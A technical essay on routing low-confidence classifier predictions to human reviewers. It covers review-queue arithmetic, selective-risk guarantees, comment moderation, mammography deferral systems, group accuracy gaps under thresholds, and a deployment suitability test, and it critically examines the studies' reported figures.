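Benchmarks only compare confidence scores with correctness labels. In a deployed system, someone also has to choose a threshold, and people have to check the cases that score below it. The results then depend on how many cases these reviewers can check and how often their judgments are correct.

### From a score to a review queue

Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong, and reviewers have time for 1,000. The operator sets a threshold on the predicted-class probability (MSP) so that 10% of held-out cases fall below it, then sends new cases below the threshold to a person. Setting the threshold needs no labels because it fixes only the number of reviews.

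The number of errors among the reviewed cases depends on the ranking. The table assumes an AUROC of 0.93, as in the 2016 test on CIFAR-10, and normally distributed scores with equal spread for correct and wrong predictions.

| Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct cases reviewed needlessly | Errors left if reviewers are wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 272 | 228 | 228 | 278 |
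| 1,000 | 361 | 139 | 639 | 239 |
| 2,000 | 433 | 67 | 1,567 | 267 |

A random choice of 1,000 cases would catch only about 50 errors. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, give a formula for the accuracy of the classifier and its reviewers together:

$$\text{combined accuracy} = \text{Acc} + \alpha \times \text{RE}(\alpha)$$

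Here Acc is the classifier's own accuracy, $\alpha$ is the share of cases reviewed, and RE, the review efficiency, is the share of reviewed cases that the classifier got wrong. With 1,000 reviews, the formula gives 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.361, or 98.6%.

The formula assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they are wrong on a share $h$ of the cases they see, the gain shrinks to $\alpha(\text{RE} - h)$. The last column of the table shows the effect. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 reviews adds 1,000 cases, on which the classifier made 72 errors and the reviewers make 100. More review therefore makes the results worse once the classifier's error rate on the next case drops below the reviewers' error rate.

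### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold set by capacity does not limit the error rate of the accepted cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the user name a maximum selective risk $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. Their algorithm searches for a threshold using $m$ labelled examples:

1. Sort the examples by confidence and try the middle value as the threshold.
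2. Count the accepted examples, $n$, and the errors among them, $e$.
3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2 m\rceil$$

4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it. Halve the search range each time, for $k$ rounds.

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $e$ errors if the true error rate is $b$. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ allows for the $k$ thresholds the search tries. With 5,000 examples and $\delta = 0.001$, $k$ is 13, and a threshold must accept at least 943 examples without an error to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%.

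Geifman and El-Yaniv used MSP as the confidence score. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 6.5% of all images. With a target error rate of 1%, it accepted 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. In all their experiments, the error rate on the accepted test images stayed below the target.

But the reported bounds do not match the stated $\delta$ of 0.001. For the 1% target, the threshold accepted about 3,911 labelled images, including 31 errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing 31 or fewer errors would be about 11%. The equation gives a bound of about 1.5% for these counts, while the paper reports 0.99%. A user who wants 99.9% confidence would have to accept fewer images.

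The guarantee also requires the labelled examples and the future inputs to come from the same distribution. Suppose 90% of the accepted inputs are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 5%. The selective risk is 0.95%. If hard inputs later make up half of those accepted, it rises to 2.75%, although the classifier and the threshold have not changed. The error rate at a given confidence can also rise, for example when the classifier is used at a new hospital. The bound does not reflect either change, because it is computed only from the old labelled examples. Restoring the guarantee requires labelled examples from the new source.

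### Comment moderation with a simulated moderator

Kivlichan and colleagues applied their formula to toxic online comments. They trained several versions of BERT, a language model, on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. The study was retrospective and used a simulated moderator, which reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and always gave the right label.

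They compared two ways of filling the queue. A common practice is to send the comments with the highest predicted toxicity $p$. The alternative is to send those with the highest $p(1-p)$, which with two classes are the comments with the lowest MSP.

The MSP queue raised the combined system's AUROC for toxicity by about 0.01, its AUPR by about 0.05, and review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the queue improved the combined system's AUROC more than any change to the model did. A plain network, dropout averaging and an ensemble of ten networks all predicted errors on those comments with an AUROC between 0.923 and 0.928.

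The gain in review efficiency depended on how many comments moderators could review. For the ordinarily trained networks on the news comments, the toxicity queue became the more efficient queue once moderators reviewed about 2% of comments. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers making more false alarms than misses, so a long list of comments classified as toxic contains many errors.

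The news comments also show that correctness labels can be misleading when one class is rare. From the Wikipedia test to the news comments, the plain network's accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%, and its AUROC for detecting errors rose from 0.923 to 0.941. But its AUROC for telling toxic comments from harmless ones fell from 0.973 to 0.780. Only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, so calling every comment harmless would have been about 97.5% accurate. A platform trying to avoid missing toxic comments has to count errors separately for each class.

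### Breast screening with recorded decisions

Two studies of breast screening used radiologists' recorded decisions. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used about 1.2 million examinations from eight German screening sites. Its network scores each examination for cancer. The system classes examinations with low scores as normal and those with high scores as suspicious, and sends the rest to a radiologist.

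The two thresholds came from validation data. In the main configuration, the lower one corresponded to a sensitivity of 97% (the share of cancers found) and the upper one to a specificity of 98% (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). Unlike a single threshold on MSP, two thresholds can account for a missed cancer being more harmful than a false alarm.

The table gives results, in percent, for two sites that contributed no data to the network's training. The test set contained 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to match the screening population.

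| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2 | 93.4 | – |
| Network alone | 84.6 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Referral, main configuration | 89.8 | 94.3 | 63.0 |
| Referral, most automation | 86.8 | 95.9 | 73.8 |
| Referral, highest sensitivity | 93.3 | 91.0 | 44.5 |

The network alone was worse than a radiologist, but the main referral configuration was better on both measures. The referred examinations kept the radiologists' original decisions, so the entire gain came from examinations the network decided. The network's AUROC for cancer was 0.982 on those examinations, compared with 0.951 on all examinations. That difference is weaker evidence, because removing the ambiguous middle scores would raise the AUROC of almost any classifier.

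This was a simulation in which the radiologist accepted every confident decision by the network. It counted only cancers that the screening programme had found, so two readers together had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The network got no credit for finding a cancer that both readers had missed and no penalty for missing it too. The company Vara funded the study and employed several of its authors.

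### Learning when the clinician is more likely to be right

A low MSP is a reason to ask a clinician only if the clinician is likely to do better. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which a journal published in 2023, built this comparison into a system called CoDoC. It learns from past cases with three pieces of information: the diagnostic network's score $z$, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. If all errors are equally serious, the best rule is to defer when

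$$P(\text{clinician right} \mid z) > P(\text{network right} \mid z)$$

If the network is right on 60% of the cases with a certain score and clinicians are right on 55%, the network should decide, even though a threshold on MSP might send those cases to a person. CoDoC uses smoothed curves to estimate how likely each is to be right at a given score, because there are often too few cancers to determine a threshold reliably. A weight sets the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

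The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. All values are percentages.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7 | 92.8 |
| Network alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6 | 91.8 |
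| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3 | 96.9 |

The last arrangement does better than ordinary double reading on both measures and needs about 1.4 fewer human readings per case. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives, though the specificities in the table imply about 21%.

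The other comparisons are less clear. Dvijotham and colleagues counted a result as "non-inferior" if it was no more than five percentage points worse. With two readers and the sensitivity setting, CoDoC would find about 14 more cancers than double reading but recall roughly 250 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues also write that CoDoC with one reader was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of that reader's workload. According to the table, it would miss about 13 more cancers than double reading and avoid about 100 false alarms.

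In a test on American mammograms, CoDoC had a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 86.7% for the network alone. The test had very few cancers, so this difference appears to mean 29 cancers found instead of 26, out of about 30. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial networks tested. With the other two, no deferral rule based on the network's score could have improved results significantly.

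Other medical studies also support letting the network decide some cases. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of detecting acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. Accuracy was 0.869 when the network read first and deferred to physicians when uncertain, 0.847 for the network alone and 0.808 for physicians alone. The uncertainty intervals for the first two accuracies overlap considerably. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, found that adding uncertainty estimates to a learned deferral rule reduced the share of patients deferred for one diagnosis from 69% to 36%, with the same F1 score.

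None of these results shows how much of the benefit comes from the confidence score, because the network's accuracy, the readers' skill and the thresholds also contribute. Sending the same number of cases to the readers at random would give a useful comparison, since only the choice of cases would differ.

### What changes in service

The moderation and mammography studies replayed recorded cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC's setting as "hypothetical". *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines AI deployed in Germany's screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram.

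Radiologists using a deployed system may accept a wrong suggestion or overrule a correct one, and a simulation leaves out these reactions. Leibig and colleagues planned to limit the system's influence by hiding the network's opinion on referred examinations. Radiologists would still receive the cases it confidently classified as normal as pre-filled reports, which could encourage quick approval. Changes in detection rates after such a system is introduced therefore reflect both the quality of its scores and how people react to them.

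True labels are also harder to get after deployment. Reviewers label the cases below the threshold, but nobody checks the accepted ones, where the missed errors are. In the example with 1,000 reviews, 139 errors remain among 9,000 accepted cases, a rate of 1.5%. If an auditor checked 300 of these at random and found five errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 3.8%. A missed cancer may take years to be discovered, which is why the British test needed 39 months of follow-up.

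### Accuracy gaps between groups

The error rate among accepted cases can be low on average but high for some groups of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested MSP thresholds on five photograph, X-ray and text datasets, each containing a misleading cue. In the chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often had a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It would then fail on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be untreated.

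Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the threshold increased, but accuracy in the least accurate group rose less or fell. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accepting only half of the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. In photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

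Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is a prediction's confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes the predictions with margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The accuracy on the remaining predictions depends on how many margins lie above $\tau$ and how many lie below $-\tau$. The table shows three hypothetical groups at a threshold of 1. Each group's margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

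| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Share accepted | Accuracy on accepted cases | Errors left per 100 cases after perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 78.8% | 45.7% | 92.1% | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 33.2% | 68.2% | 10.6 |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 33.2% | 31.8% | 22.7 |

The gap between the top two groups grows from 19 to 24 percentage points, and accuracy in the bottom group falls. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including these, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below.

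The last column shows the error rates if reviewers correct every rejected case. Errors fall in all three groups, and the gap between the first two shrinks from 19 errors per 100 cases to 7. But the second group's error rate is now almost three times the first group's, up from about twice. Which comparison matters depends on whether rejected people get a good human decision or no answer. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the accepted cases.

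Separate thresholds for each group would not solve the problem. To reach 92% accuracy on accepted cases, the middle group would need a threshold so high that it accepted only about five cases in a million. No threshold above zero would help the bottom group.

Jones and colleagues instead used group DRO, which trains the classifier to minimise the loss of the worst group. The groups then had similar accuracies and margin curves, and higher thresholds improved results for the worst group too, though small gaps remained in two datasets. The method requires group labels during training. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, suggest using multicalibration to make estimates of correctness reliable within subgroups. This could lower the scores of confident errors in a group on which the classifier does poorly and send them to review, but only if the groups can be identified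 from the available data.

### Checking a whole deployment

The suitability filter tests whether a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data has fallen by more than an agreed margin $m$. Pouget and colleagues compute 12 signals for each input, including MSP, entropy and the largest logit. A logistic regression, trained on labelled data from the original source, turns these signals into a probability that the prediction is correct. The filter averages these probabilities over the new data and over a test set from the original source, then applies a statistical test to the difference between the two averages. It returns "suitable" if the test rules out a fall larger than $m$, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

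They ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions, with $m$ set to zero. In the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points, the filter never returned "suitable". When accuracy had risen by more than three points, it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time. However, the experiments reused 46 sets of images and three trained networks in many combinations, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

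Like the guaranteed threshold, the filter relies on probabilities that may be wrong on new data. Suppose the classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but the estimated accuracies are 88% and 85%. The estimated fall of three points is within a margin of five, so, given enough data, the filter wrongly outputs "suitable".

Pouget and colleagues propose correcting the margin with a small labelled sample from the new source:

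$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{new}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. In the example, the two values are −0.02 and 0.05, so $m'$ is −0.02. The estimated accuracy on the new data would then have to be at least 90%, and the filter correctly withholds approval. The experiments did not use this correction. It requires labels, which the filter was meant to do without, and those labels would also give a direct estimate of accuracy. The correction is therefore most useful if one labelled sample can serve for many later checks, which requires the estimation error to stay roughly the same.
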